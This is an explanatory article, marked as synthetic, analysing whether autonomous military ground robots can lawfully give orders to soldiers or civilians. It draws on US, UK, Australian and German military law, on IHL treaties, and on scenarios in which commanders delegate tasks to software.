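# Who may give orders in war: human command authority as a limit on autonomous ground robots

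## What does it mean to say that only humans can give lawful orders?

A military ground robot is a land vehicle or legged machine with no person aboard. Armies also call it an unmanned or uncrewed ground vehicle (UGV). Some carry supplies, bring back the wounded or lay mines, and some carry guns. They are no longer rare. Mukhina (2026), in *Ukrainian combat robot gets stuck in mud near Russian border*, put Ukraine's total for October 2026 at 31,398 ground robot missions.

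A common view holds that autonomous ground robots may carry out orders but can never give lawful ones, and that they cannot stand in for a commander or for the soldiers who deal with civilians. This is closer to an inference than to a written rule. It draws on each country's military discipline, the policies of defence ministries, and international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict. The main texts of IHL are the Hague Regulations, the Geneva Conventions and their Additional Protocols.

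### One word, three listeners

Suppose an army posts a tracked robot with a camera, a machine gun and a loudspeaker at a road junction near the front. During one morning, a private from that army, an enemy infantryman and a local farmer separately walk up the road. The robot broadcasts the word "stop" to each of them through its loudspeaker.

If a robot's loudspeaker says "halt" to a private, the word may be an order under military discipline, depending on where it came from. If a sergeant with authority over the private spoke into a microphone two kilometres back, the loudspeaker relayed the sergeant's order, and a private who walks on has disobeyed the sergeant. If software produced the word and no person chose it, there is no superior to disobey. The private might still have good reason to stop, as a driver does at a washed-out bridge. The private might even have a duty to stop, if a commander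 has already told the whole unit to halt at that junction whenever the loudspeaker sounds. In that case the robot supplies the signal, but the duty comes from the commander's earlier order.

The enemy infantryman owes the robot's army no obedience. "Stop" is a demand to surrender, backed by a machine gun, and the infantryman breaks no law by running away or shooting back. Once the infantryman clearly surrenders, though, IHL forbids the other side to attack. Soldiers have already surrendered to robots. Forsal's *To już nie jest science fiction. Rosjanie poddali się robotowi*, a Polish news report, describes footage that the Ukrainian manufacturer DevDroid released in January 2026. Three Russian soldiers come out of a wrecked farmyard, lie down in the snow in front of an armed robot and wait for a Ukrainian team to collect them. According to Forsal, the first two were following the commands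 of the robot's human operator. The place and date of the filming are unknown. By October 2026 the Ukrainian army was claiming more than 250 prisoners from a single counteroffensive. Walsroder Zeitung's *Ukraine-Krieg* reported that the army had set down remotely steered robots behind the Russian lines during that operation.

The farmer is outside military discipline and is not fighting anyone, so "Stop" is an exercise of power over a civilian. An army sometimes has that power, for instance in territory it occupies, but it also has duties towards the person it orders. A farmer who keeps walking, and who may be deaf or may not know the language, has not committed a soldier's offence of disobedience. Nor has the farmer become a target, because IHL forbids attacks on civilians unless they take a direct part in the fighting, and ignoring a loudspeaker does not amount to that. Armies are already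 considering robots for this kind of post. *US Army competition explores military uses for humanoid robots* (Terrill, 2026) lists checkpoint security among the tasks that the U.S. Army has in mind for humanoids.

Some instructions to civilians involve no power. On 25 April 2026 a Ukrainian unit sent a robot to fetch a 77-year-old woman who was walking out of the contested ground near Lyman. An operator had painted a message on a blanket across the robot. Defense News' *Ukraine ramps up ground robot production to spare soldiers, haul ammo* (2026) translates it as "Grandma, get on!" Although the message was phrased as a command, in law it was an offer that she had no duty to accept.

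The legal character of an instruction depends far less on its wording than on who is behind it, who receives it, and the legal relationship between them.

### Orders, command and tasking

A military order is an instruction from a superior to a subordinate. A lawful order is one that a service member is legally required to obey, because it comes from someone with authority over that member, serves a military purpose and stays within the law.

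Walker-Munro's *Autonomous systems, superior orders and manifest unlawfulness* quotes the High Court of Australia's description of military service as involving "the right of a member superior in rank to give lawful orders" and the obligation of the member inferior in rank to obey them. This describes a relation between two people who both belong to the armed forces, and a military vehicle does not belong to that institution in the same way. The court was not considering robots, however, so the passage should not be read as a ruling on them.

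A lawful order must fall within the superior's authority. Walker-Munro gives the example of an instruction to walk the superior's poodle, which the subordinate may ignore. An instruction to do something obviously illegal is not a lawful order, whatever the rank of the person who gave it. Soldiers may otherwise presume that an instruction is lawful if it comes from a superior acting within that officer's professional competence and nothing about it is clearly illegal. Australian law also protects a soldier who obeyed an unlawful order but did not know, and could not reasonably have known, that it was unlawful.

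Under that presumption, the soldier gives credit to an officer because the officer has a rank and a field of competence that the law recognises. An instruction from software has neither, unless an officer adopts it. Walker-Munro therefore treats the machine as an adviser whose output people must check before they issue an order or act on one, and holds that a machine should never make a decision alone. This last point is a recommendation about good practice, not a statement of an existing prohibition.

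Command is the legal authority that a state gives a person over members of its armed forces, with the duties attached to it. An order is a single act, while command is the standing position that entitles a person to give orders and makes that person answerable for what the unit does. *Command Responsibility* (2021), a law journal article on autonomous weapons, points out that commanders do not directly control each engagement even when all their subordinates are human. They control operations more broadly and are responsible for their forces' compliance with IHL. A person can therefore command a unit that uses robots without operating the robots personally. A machine that handled every engagement well would still not be doing a commander's job, because a commander must also answer for what others do.

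Tasking means giving a machine a goal or an instruction, and it creates no legal duty in the machine. It can look exactly like an order, and increasingly it sounds like one too. One of the humanoids that Terrill describes followed voice commands, and the U.S. Army has given a prize to Velocity Explorations for software that Kent, in *How Robotics Competition Champions are Shaping the Future of Military Tech*, describes as translating "command intent into discrete actions" for humanoid robots. But the army would investigate a private who ignored "hold this position" for an offence, whereas it would repair a robot that rolled away after the same words, and might question the operator.

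Under these definitions, the popular formula is imprecise about both giving and obeying orders. A robot does not give lawful orders, and strictly speaking it does not obey them either, because obedience requires a duty that one could breach.

Grimal and Pollard, in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, ask whether an artificial intelligence with a physical body could give an order to a human combatant, and whether it should refuse one. They imagine a future machine that might refuse an instruction that appeared manifestly unlawful, breached IHL or national rules of engagement, or seemed immoral. One can accept their case for refusal without granting the machine any authority. An army could build a robot that halts when its tasking fails a legal check, much as it fits a weapon with a safety catch, and the halt would create no duty in anyone. An order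 is different because it is supposed to change what another person must do.

### From remote steering to autonomous weapons

How often the problem arises depends on how much the machine does by itself. With remote steering, the least autonomous case, a person drives the vehicle and operates whatever is mounted on it. According to Forsal, one DevDroid gun robot can have two operators at once, one for the tracked chassis and one for the turret. If an operator gives an order through a loudspeaker on such a machine, the only question is the ordinary one of whether that operator has authority over the listener.

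Supervised autonomy is further along the scale. The machine performs some function by itself, such as following a route or tracking a moving object, while a person watches and can step in. An autonomous weapon is at the far end. Once activated, it selects and attacks targets without further human action.

These describe functions, and one vehicle can combine several of them. A supply robot that finds its own way across a field is highly autonomous but is not a weapon. A gun turret that picks its own targets is an autonomous weapon even if somebody has to tow it into place. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) describes the ground robots in use as mostly still remotely operated, with autonomy so far tending to cover specific tasks such as highlighting enemy positions. For now, a voice from a robot will therefore usually be a person's voice. The harder case, in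 which no person chose the words, would require only a motion sensor and a recording.

Debates about control use a shorthand about loops:

- With a human in the loop, the machine cannot use force until a person approves that use.
- With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it.
- With the human out of the loop, the machine uses force and no person is in a position to approve or stop it.

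All of these concern the use of force. The robot at the junction could have a human in the loop for every round it fires and still play "Stop" automatically to everyone who passes. An army could therefore meet the strictest standard for firing the gun without settling who gives the orders played over the loudspeaker.

### What official texts contain

The U.S. Army's notice for xTechHumanoid, a humanoid robot competition it opened in 2025, contains nothing about orders or command. One might expect a written rule that only humans may give lawful orders to appear in the Army's publications on humanoid robots, since these are the machines that people could most easily mistake for soldiers. The notice, *xTechHumanoid competition militarizes humanoid technology for Soldiers* (Hepburn, 2025), calls for prototypes "capable of working alongside Soldiers" and covers prize money, eligibility and the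 final trials. It also lists doctrine, training and force structure among the things that the competition will inform, which suggests that the Army regards its doctrine for these machines as unfinished. Kent's September 2026 account of the winners describes the Army as looking to robotics to "give commanders more options", which implies that commanders are people but does not state this as a rule.

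Older statements come closer to saying that only humans can give lawful orders. An undated article from U.S. Indo-Pacific Command, about a research project on small units working with robots, describes the Army's aim as having "humans in control and making decisions on the battlefield". An aim is weaker than a rule, and "making decisions" is broader and vaguer than giving orders. DSIAC's *U.S. Army Clarifies Rules on Autonomous Armed Robots* (2019) records an assurance that the U.S. Department of Defense gave that year, after publicity about a project to automate aiming in combat vehicles, that humans would always have the final decision on lethal action. The assurance is firm, but it covers the use of force, not the giving of orders. It is also stricter than the department's own policy, Directive 3000.09, which calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force and allows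 the level to vary with the system and its use.

The wording closest to the popular formula comes from *a new era of robotic systems is here and its not skynet*, an article on the popular military website We Are The Mighty. The article states that autonomous systems "do not replace command authority". That may well describe what designers intend, but the article has no official standing, so its statement binds nobody.

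Doctrine is of limited help here because its writers were not thinking about armed robots. Under mission command, the U.S. Army's approach to leading units, a commander sets out the purpose of an operation and leaves subordinates room to decide how to achieve it. In a paper from AUSA, the Association of the U.S. Army, the security scholar Robert Bunker examined how armed robots would fit into this approach. "No military theorists imagined armed robot systems," Bunker writes, and machines do not understand "honor, integrity or self-sacrifice". Mission command relies on subordinates' judgment and loyalty, so it plainly assumes they are human. But this does not mean the doctrine prohibits machine subordinates, since nobody had reason to question that assumption.

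None of these statements explicitly contains the rule that only humans can give lawful orders. Some field manual may come closer, but on the public record the rule is inferred from law and policy. An inferred rule can be sound, but it is only as strong as its premises, and here the premises differ a good deal.

### Three claims inside the limit

People who defend the limit usually rely on some combination of three claims: that a machine cannot hold command, that it cannot replace human judgment over force, and that it cannot replace soldiers in dealing with people. One can accept any of these claims and reject the others.

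The claim that a machine cannot hold command is about legal status. A state confers command, which combines authority over people with liability to answer for them. Better sensors or reasoning would not give a machine command, just as a brilliant civilian strategist cannot order a platoon to advance. If the claim is right, even a flawless robot could advise a private but would not be the private's superior. Opponents would have to show that a state could legally give a machine this authority, or that a commander could legally delegate some of it to one.

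The claim about judgment over force is far more contested, and the quality of the machine does matter to it. It concerns whether a person must decide, approve or at least supervise when a weapon attacks someone, and lawyers and governments disagree about how close that involvement must be. *Command Responsibility* suggests that the United States might read "meaningful human control" as covering measures that carry out a commander's intent and keep human judgment over force, while more hesitant states might read it as direct human control of every action by the weapon. The article proposes requiring whatever control responsible command needs. A government could agree that no robot will ever be an officer and still field autonomous weapons under a human officer's authority.

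Dealing with people is the loosest of the three. It covers the surrendering infantryman and the farmer, as well as all civil-military engagement, which is soldiers' work with local people, officials and aid groups, such as liaison, negotiation, warnings and claims. The claim rests partly on duties that IHL places on the parties to a conflict, and partly on a practical judgment that machines are bad at this work because they may misread a gesture or fail to notice that someone has not understood. Unlike a rule about legal status, that judgment can become outdated. Near Lyman, the robot did the carrying while people chose the words, painted them on the blanket and watched through a drone overhead.

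## Why does the law treat only a person as able to give an order?

A soldier who ignores an order can go to prison, and American law allows the death penalty for the most serious wartime cases. Courts therefore need a way to tell an order from a suggestion or a warning. They take their tests from their country's code of military discipline, which is the closest thing in law to a statement of who can give orders.

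### Disobedience in American law

Congress defines the American offences in the Uniform Code of Military Justice (UCMJ), a statute dating from 1950. Articles 90, 91 and 92 cover disobedience. The President issues the Manual for Courts-Martial, which lists what the prosecution must prove for each offence and explains the terms. The table draws on the statute, as printed in govinfo's *Title 10*, and on the Department of Defense's *Punitive Articles*, the part of the Manual on individual offences.

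| Offence | Who must have given the order | What the accused must have known | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 90 | The accused's superior commissioned officer | The order, and that it came from that superior | Wilful disobedience |
| Article 91(2) | A warrant, noncommissioned or petty officer | The order, and that the giver held such a rank | Wilful disobedience |
| Article 92(1) | The President, the secretary of a relevant department, or a senior commander | Nothing; ignorance is no defence | Any violation |
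| Article 92(2) | Any member of the armed forces whose order the accused had a duty to obey | The order | Any failure to obey |

Article 92(2) has the widest reach, covering "any other lawful order issued by a member of the armed forces". The giver need not outrank the recipient. The Manual mentions sentinels and military police as people a soldier may have to obey without being their subordinate. Under Article 92(1) even civilians can give binding orders, since the offices of President and departmental secretary carry the power to publish general orders for a whole service.

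Doing a superior's work does not always bring a soldier under Article 91. The Manual excludes an "acting" noncommissioned officer, who fills the post without holding the rank. Disobeying that soldier's order may still be an offence under Article 92(2), but that article also requires the person giving the order to be a member of the armed forces.

The order must also be lawful. In *United States v. Deisher* (2005), the United States Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces listed the essential attributes of a lawful order: it must come from "a person authorized by applicable law to give such an order", its words must tell the recipient to do, or not to do, a specific act, and it must relate to a military duty. According to the Manual, the giver's authority can come from law, regulation, the custom of the service or another order. Military duty includes whatever is reasonably necessary to accomplish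 a mission or to protect the morale, discipline and usefulness of a unit, but not an officer's purely private ends. An order also may not conflict with the recipient's statutory or constitutional rights.

Soldiers rarely have time to work through such a list, so American law, like Australian law, favors the person giving the order. Under the Manual, a court may infer that an order to perform a military duty is lawful unless it is patently illegal, and a subordinate who disobeys it takes the risk of being wrong. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual likewise says that subordinates need not screen their superiors' orders for questionable points of legality, in a passage reprinted in The Orders Project's *A Sourcebook for Advising Military Personnel* (2025). Such screening would be hard anyway, because American military law has no exact definition of an unlawful order, as an analysis in the legal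 publication Lawfare points out.

The rules on how an order is communicated are much looser. Under the Manual, an order can take any form and be sent by any means, as long as the recipient can understand it. A person could shout it, send it as a text message or deliver it through a loudspeaker on a robot.

### A robot at the gate

Imagine a robot with a camera, a motion sensor and a loudspeaker at the gate of an American base. A private walks towards it at night, and the loudspeaker plays the word "halt". The private hears it clearly but keeps walking.

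If the motion sensor set off the recording, nobody was watching, and no standing rule tells soldiers to stop there, the private has probably not disobeyed an order. The prosecutor's best option is Article 92(2), and most of its requirements are met. "Halt" calls for a specific act. Guarding a gate is a military duty, and a brief stop for a check conflicts with none of the private's rights. The private understood the word, and an order can be given over a loudspeaker. But the prosecutor also has to prove that a member of the armed forces issued the order, and there is no one to name. The Manual's model charges for Articles 90 and 91 have a blank for the name and status of the person who gave the order.

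The inference of lawfulness helps the prosecution show that an order was lawful, but it does not prove that a service member issued one. The giver's authority is one of the attributes of lawfulness in *Deisher*, so a prosecutor might try to presume that as well. The attempt should fail because the issue of an order by a service member is a separate element under Article 92(2), which the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt, and because the private could rebut any presumption by producing the robot's log.

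In *Deisher*, it was clear who had given the order but not how it had been worded. A staff sergeant who worked as an Air Force investigator testified that, after an altercation, he had told an airman three times in one day to have no contact with another airman. One version was a formal "lawful order" in front of the airman's first sergeant, while the versions given in the car sounded more like friendly advice to stay out of trouble. The sergeant could not recall the exact words he used in the car, and nobody had written anything down until a month later. The trial judge left it to the court-martial panel to decide whether the order was lawful. The appeal court held that this was a question of law for the judge and set aside the conviction on that charge. With the robot at the gate, the log would show the exact word and the second at which the loudspeaker played it, but the prosecution would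 have no sergeant to call as a witness.

If instead a sergeant in the guardroom sees the private on the camera and presses a button that plays the same recording, the sergeant has given an order. A charge under Article 91 could still fail, because the private must actually have known that the order came from a noncommissioned officer, and he could not tell that from a recorded voice at an empty gate. The prosecutor could prove knowledge by circumstantial evidence, such as a briefing in which the unit learned that the guardroom controls the loudspeaker.

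Article 92(2) suits these facts better because it requires the accused to know of the order but not the giver's rank, and someone guarding a gate by camera is arguably a sentinel. The defence would answer that a private who thought the voice was an automatic recording did not know of any order. It is uncertain how a court-martial would decide. An army could avoid the argument simply by putting a notice on the robot that a sentry is speaking through it.

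The result changes again if the base commander has published a rule that everyone must halt when the gate robot sounds. The private has then broken the commander's rule, even if no person was awake near the gate. Article 90 does not apply, because it covers only orders directed specifically at the subordinate and excludes standing orders. If the commander is senior enough to issue general orders, Article 92(1) applies and the private cannot plead ignorance. For a more junior commander's rule, Article 92(2) requires proof that the private knew of it. Without that proof, the prosecutor could charge dereliction of duty under Article 92(3), which also covers a soldier who reasonably should have known of a duty, including one imposed by a standard operating procedure.

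Someone standing at the gate cannot tell these situations apart by listening. A private who wrongly guesses that the voice is a recording may have disobeyed a sergeant, so it is safest to halt every time. In practice, soldiers may well obey machines that have no authority over them because a person might be speaking.

### Britain, Australia and Germany

British law gives less support to the view that only a person can give an order. Under section 12 of the UK's *Armed Forces Act 2006*, a person subject to service law commits an offence if "he disobeys a lawful command" and either intends to disobey or is reckless about it. The section does not specify who must have given the command. The official notes to the Act define a command as any order apart from routine and standing orders, which does little to settle whether only a person can give one. They add that an order to commit a crime would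 not be lawful.

In 2011, the Court of Appeal dismissed a naval medic's appeal against a conviction under section 12. In its judgment, published by The National Archives, the court noted that the Act does not define "lawful command" and turned to the Manual of Service Law, the military's official guide. The manual has a chapter on this group of offences, *Non-criminal conduct (disciplinary) offences* (2017).

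In the gate example, a British prosecutor would therefore have to persuade a court that a sound nobody chose to make can be a "command", but would not have to prove that it came from "a member of the armed forces". Ordinary usage is against the prosecutor, since a command normally comes from someone who commands, but Parliament left the meaning of the word open.

How an order is delivered matters as little in Britain as in America. *Disobedience to lawful commands* (1996), a British provision since repealed, covered a lawful command "by whatever means communicated to him".

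If the sergeant pressed the button, a British private might be easier to convict than an American one. A private who suspects that someone in the guardroom is speaking, and walks on anyway, is arguably reckless, whereas Article 91 requires actual knowledge. If the commander has made a standing rule for the gate, the British offence is *Contravention of standing orders*, under section 13 of the same Act. It covers anyone subject to service law who knew of the rule or could reasonably be expected to know of it. The maximum sentence is two years, compared with ten for disobeying a command. The notes to the Act attribute the difference to the vital part that obedience to some commands can play in an operation.

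Australian authority is more explicit about people. The High Court's description of military service, though not written with robots in mind, refers to both the giver and the recipient of an order as a "member" of the forces. The court also described the superior's right as existing "in its most absolute form". Walker-Munro adds that an order given in operations against the enemy obliges the recipient to use the "utmost exertions" to carry it out, a heavier burden than orders impose elsewhere. A machine with that right could demand that people risk their lives, which is a good reason not to read the law as giving a machine the right unless the wording is clear.

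German law puts more weight than American law on what an order requires. Grimal and Pollard contrast it with the American position, under which a soldier may disobey only when the act ordered is clearly unlawful. In Germany, an order must be compatible with human dignity and be of "use for service". Under Section 11 of the Soldiers Act, the statute on soldiers' rights and duties, a soldier who does not carry out an order that violates human dignity has not disobeyed.

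A German soldier who ignores a recorded "halt" triggered by a motion sensor at a gate can argue that it was not an order. Germany's Military Penal Code defines an order as an instruction that a military superior gives to a subordinate, and a motion sensor is not a military superior. The soldier could also object that taking orders from a machine is itself an affront to dignity, but this argument is weaker because the dignity rule is aimed at orders that degrade someone, and a recorded "halt" degrades nobody. The objection would have more force if software were sending soldiers to their deaths.

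### Responsible command in the treaties

International law, by contrast, deals with command mainly to determine which groups count as lawful armed forces, which depends partly on who leads them. It does not make disobeying a sergeant an offence.

Under Article 1 of the Hague Regulations of 1907, militias and volunteer corps have the rights and duties of belligerents if they are "commanded by a person responsible for his subordinates", wear a distinctive sign, carry arms openly and respect the laws of war. Article 4 of the Third Geneva Convention of 1949 repeats the command condition word for word for militias and resistance movements whose members claim prisoner-of-war status.

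This condition is the clearest use of the word "person" in the treaties. If a volunteer corps were commanded by a computer program and no human answered for its members, they could lose their protection when captured. But the drafters wrote the condition for irregular groups. Article 4 lists a state's regular armed forces separately and does not attach the condition to them, although many lawyers think it applies to them by implication.

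Article 43 of Additional Protocol I of 1977 covers both kinds of force in one definition. It defines armed forces as organised forces, groups and units "under a command responsible to that Party for the conduct of its subordinates". The definition no longer uses the word "person". "A command" could be a headquarters or an institution, so on a very literal reading software might form part of it. But the article also requires an internal disciplinary system that enforces compliance with IHL, and no one can discipline a program the way they can discipline a soldier.

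Article 87 implies more strongly that commanders are people. States must require "military commanders" to prevent breaches of the Conventions and the Protocol and, where necessary, to suppress and report them. The duty covers "members of the armed forces under their command and other persons under their control". Commanders must also make sure, "commensurate with their level of responsibility", that their subordinates know their obligations. The United States has signed but not ratified the Protocol, so these articles do not bind it as treaty law, but the Hague Regulations and the Third Geneva Convention do.

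Article 87 imposes duties on commanders. In a passage on autonomous weapons, the Pentagon's Law of War Manual says that the rules on attacks "impose obligations on persons" and that an inanimate object could not assume an obligation. By the same logic, a robot could not be the commander whom Article 87 describes. The passage also leaves room for autonomous weapons, because if a weapon has no legal obligations, the law does not require the weapon itself to make legal judgments, and a human who meets the obligations on attacks may use it. The manual is influential, but it is one department's reading of the law, and the passage does not address who may give orders to soldiers.

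*Autonomous weapons systems* (Corn, 2016) explains more fully why the treaties insist on responsible command. Geoffrey Corn, an American law professor, starts from the claim that soldiers are autonomous weapon systems. A soldier reasons independently, and no amount of training can guarantee what a particular soldier will do. The law still allows soldiers to fight, Corn argues, because each of them acts as the agent of a responsible command. Basic training teaches soldiers to obey orders, including orders to hold fire when their instinct is to shoot. Unit commanders add further training and build a culture that combines aggression with restraint, and they face criminal liability if they fail. On this view, the privilege of taking part in hostilities belongs only to people who can reason for themselves and who belong to an organisation able to manage that reasoning.

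A truly autonomous weapon does not fit this arrangement. The field commander can decide when to release it but cannot shape how it reasons, and so has to trust its judgment. Corn compares the weapon to a replacement soldier sent straight from basic training into combat, but concedes that the comparison is too generous, since even that soldier would start to absorb the unit's culture on arrival. Corn concludes that the decisive legal checks must move to the stage when the weapon is developed and bought. Lawyers, developers and procurement officials can then set its limits and test whether it complies with the law at least as well as the best-trained soldier would.

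Corn does not want a ban; a weapon that passed those checks could fight under a human commander. The chapter discusses machines only as subordinates, but its argument needs only a short extension to cover machines that give orders. If responsible command requires someone who trains subordinates, sets an example for them and faces punishment for neglecting them, then a machine commander would fail to meet at least the last of these requirements, however good its tactics.

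### Could a state change the rule?

All these texts presuppose a human commander, but none was written to exclude machines. How much that matters depends on the argument the texts are used to support.

The argument from wording is that legislators chose terms only people can satisfy: "a member of the armed forces" in Article 92(2), a "superior commissioned officer" in Article 90, and "a person authorized to issue such order" in Article 84, which deals with medical quarantine. Congress in 1950 was not choosing between sergeants and robots, so these words are poor evidence that anyone considered machine authority and rejected it. That makes little difference to the private at the gate, because a criminal court has to find every element proved and cannot convict on the theory that Congress would have added robots if it had thought of them. The army may still post the robot at the gate under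 this wording, but disobeying the robot's unprompted "halt" is not a crime under these articles.

The written law is also a weaker obstacle to letting a machine give orders under Article 92(1) than under Article 92(2). The statutory text of Article 92(1) refers to "any lawful general order or regulation" without listing who may issue one. That list is in the Manual, which a President can amend by executive order, as happened in December 2024 according to the Department of Defense's *Current Publications* page. Adding a machine to the list would still invite a challenge in court.

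The argument from responsibility is stronger because it explains why the law is worded as it is. Military law gives superiors unusual power and makes them answerable for how they use it. Article 93 of the UCMJ, for instance, punishes cruelty towards "any person subject to his orders". A sergeant who mistreats a private can be tried, but a private mistreated by a machine would have to look for a human responsible for it.

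But an order can bind soldiers even if the person who gave it is absent or no longer in post. Under the Manual, a general order remains in force when another officer takes over the command, until it expires or someone rescinds it, so soldiers may be following an order from a general who retired years ago. The law appears to require only that someone currently holds the office and could withdraw the order, not that this person wrote it.

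In *Meaningful Human Command* (2023), the philosopher and cognitive scientist Devitt makes a related proposal for autonomous systems. It is modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients decide on their medical treatment before they lose the capacity to do so. Commanders would work with a system in training and simulation, then authorise its future actions in an "advance control directive". On this account, people could give the command before the system acts and would not need constant direct control, but they would still make the decision and be responsible for the result.

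The most direct reply to both arguments is that a state could change its own statutes, as legislatures often do. Congress rewrote Articles 89 and 90 in 2016. In June, the House of Commons passed the UK's *Armed Forces Bill* (2026), whose main purpose is to renew the 2006 Act, to the Lords. Congress could add a sentence to Article 92 making it an offence to ignore a designated machine's signal, and the private at the gate would then be guilty even if nobody was on duty.

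Such an amendment would not necessarily make the robot a superior. Drivers who ignore a red light commit an offence, but their duty to stop comes from the legislature and the authority that installed the light. A court could read a new Article 92 in the same way, treating the robot as the signal and Congress, or the official who designated the machine, as the source of the duty. To make the robot itself a superior, a state would have to give it a rank, a field of authority and some substitute for the liability that human superiors bear. Grimal and Pollard imagine a chain of command in which an autonomous weapon can give orders to a human as well as receive them, but a state would have to legislate to create one.

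Germany's constitution protects human dignity and forbids even constitutional amendments that would abandon that principle. If German judges ever held that a certain kind of machine command violates dignity, parliament could not overturn the ruling with an ordinary statute.

Treaties constrain states differently, because a state cannot use its own legislation to excuse breaking one. They probably allow a machine to direct a few soldiers under a human captain, provided the captain takes on the duties a human squad leader would have under Article 87. They leave much less room for an army in which software commands and no person at any level is responsible to the state for what the soldiers do.

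## Can a commander delegate orders to a machine?

Officers routinely delegate. A captain tells a lieutenant to have the platoon at a crossroads by noon, and the lieutenant leaves the details to a sergeant. Each of them can give orders because each holds a rank. A machine has no rank, so the captain cannot make it part of the chain of command just by giving it a task. But the captain can let a machine do much of the work of preparing an order, including choosing what the soldiers are to do. Whether the soldiers must then obey depends on where in the process a person made a decision.

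### One change of route, four times over

Suppose a squad sets out before dawn to walk eight kilometres to a supply point. A lieutenant directs it from a headquarters in the rear, and a sergeant leads it on foot. Every soldier wears a small screen linked to planning software, which combines drone video with reports from other units. At 5:40 the software detects fresh digging on the road ahead, a possible sign of mines, and the screens show a new route over a ridge to the east.

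If the lieutenant watched the drone video, chose the ridge and typed the change, the order is the lieutenant's and the software only relayed it, as a radio would. But the software may also have turned the typed sentence into a line on a map, which creates a new risk of mistranslation. If the lieutenant wrote "east of the river" and the screens show a line to the west, soldiers who follow the line are doing something nobody ordered. They have hardly disobeyed, though, because they never learned what the order was.

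In the second version, the software offers the lieutenant three routes and the lieutenant taps the ridge route. The lieutenant didn't draft the order but still gave it. Staff officers have long written orders for commanders to sign, and the tests in military law concern who issued an order, not how long that person thought about it. An order given by a tap after two seconds therefore binds the squad as firmly as one given after an hour's study. A lieutenant who taps the top option every time is still giving orders and remains answerable for them, but contributes little judgment to them.

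In the third version, the lieutenant is asleep at 5:40. The night before, the lieutenant told the squad to follow the route on the screens until noon, as long as the route stayed east of the river and out of the villages. The ridge route is within those limits, so the squad has to take it under the lieutenant's order. Much the same would be true if the lieutenant had told the squad to follow a local guide. A soldier who wandered off would be disobeying the lieutenant, even though the guide is a civilian with no authority over anyone.

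American courts expect an order to direct a specific act, which may limit how much a lieutenant can leave to routing software. A standing rule to halt at a gate names one act, but the software can choose among thousands of paths, some of which the lieutenant would never have picked. "Follow the line on the screen, within this area, until noon" is probably specific enough. "Do whatever the screen tells you" probably is not, and a lieutenant who gave that instruction would no longer be doing a commander's job. It is hard to predict how a court would rule on orders between these two.

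In the last version, nobody told the squad to follow the screens. The software had only supplied maps, but after an update it began sending route changes by itself. No person has seen this route change and no earlier order covers it, so it is not an order. The same is true if the lieutenant did set limits and the software sends the squad west of the river anyway. The squad has a useful warning about mines, but its existing order to take the road still stands.

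This last situation may be brief. Once the sergeant looks at the screen, decides that the digging looks real and says, "We're going over the ridge," the sergeant has given an order. Whether the sergeant was free to leave the road is a question about a subordinate's discretion, which armies dealt with long before they had software. Soldiers receive an instruction before any human has seen it only if the software sends it to each of them directly, with no leader in between. Personal screens, earpieces and smart glasses make that easier to do by accident. An army could avoid this by sending route changes only to the sergeant's screen.

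One product in development blurs the line between the second and third versions. Military Times' *Defense startup raises $61 million to put AI into a wrist-worn display* (2026) describes Alpha, a forearm screen that the Californian company Smack Technologies is developing for troops who cannot reach their commanders. Andy Markoff, the company's chief executive, says the software encodes the commander's goal and constraints in advance and then offers the wearer options, but is not supposed to make the decisions. If the device works that way, the commander sets the limits, the software drafts options, and the wearer adopts one. In September 2026, Smack had been working on Alpha for about four months and did not yet have a working prototype.

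### Could an embodied AI order a human combatant?

Grimal and Pollard ask whether a commander can delegate orders to a more capable machine than any of these. Their "embodied artificial intelligence" is a future system that makes decisions well enough to count, at first sight, as "conscious". It might be a missile that checks its target again before striking, an unarmed scout or a humanoid member of a special operations team. In their account, it differs from an autonomous weapon because it can refuse an order to use force.

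The article describes a hypothetical chain of command in which a weapon can give orders to a human, but it does not explain what would oblige the human to obey. In its examples, the embodied AI gives orders only to a weapon. Most of the article is about when machines should refuse orders.

Grimal and Pollard's argument does give a machine one way to acquire something close to authority. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and to take all feasible precautions to spare civilians. If an army owns a system that verifies targets better than its officers do, they argue, a commander will sometimes have to use it, because not using it would cause avoidable civilian deaths. They expect such systems to direct human decision-makers and want commanders to respect a system's refusal to attack.

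Grimal and Pollard allow some exceptions, and a commander with only a few such systems may keep them for a more important task. Grimal and Pollard also expect American commanders to have more freedom to leave the machine unused, because American doctrine requires reasonable precautions, while German doctrine requires the responsible leader to verify that every target is military.

Suppose the lieutenant in the example is about to shell a farmhouse on the ridge, and the software reports children inside. The lieutenant may have a legal duty to take the report seriously and call off the attack. But the same would be true if a private had radioed back the same report, and nobody would say the private had given the lieutenant an order. Article 57 creates the duty and places it on the lieutenant. A machine that can supply a fact that makes an attack unlawful has real power over what an officer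 may do, but much less than the power to send the officer somewhere. The argument also has little force outside attacks, since it gives the squad no reason to obey the software about which path to walk.

### What a soldier owes to an instruction shaped by a machine

A more immediate problem arises when a human gives an order based on facts that a machine got wrong. The soldier who receives the order must then consider two bodies of law, the defence of superior orders and the duty to disobey.

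Someone accused of a crime raises the defence of superior orders by claiming that a superior ordered the act. Under the charter of the Nuremberg tribunal, this was not a defence, but judges could reduce the punishment because of it. Most national law is more lenient. Grimal and Pollard sort domestic courts into three groups: some always accept the defence, some accept it if the soldier believed the order was lawful, and some accept it only if that belief was reasonable. The United States is in the last group. An American soldier loses the defence if the soldier knew the order was unlawful, or if "a person of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known. Australian law has a similar test. Before the International Criminal Court, the accused must show that they were legally obliged to obey, that they did not know the order was unlawful, and that the order was not manifestly unlawful.

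"Manifestly" means an ordinary person would see the illegality straight away. Canadian doctrine describes an act that would shock the conscience of every reasonable, right-thinking person, and gives beating a detainee as an example. Soldiers have a duty, not just a right, to disobey manifestly unlawful orders. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes IHL and publishes a study of its unwritten rules, lists this duty as customary law, so it binds every state.

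Soldiers' freedom to question the basis for an order varies from country to country, as two cases from the Iraq war show. In 2006 First Lieutenant Ehren Watada of the U.S. Army refused to deploy because he considered the war illegal. He did not persuade the court and eventually left the Army with an "other than honorable" discharge. A German major had refused to work on a NATO information technology project that might have supported the same war. Germany's Federal Administrative Court acquitted him in 2005, relying on his constitutional right to freedom of conscience. A German soldier who objected on grounds of conscience to orders shaped by software could therefore try an argument that an American soldier probably could not.

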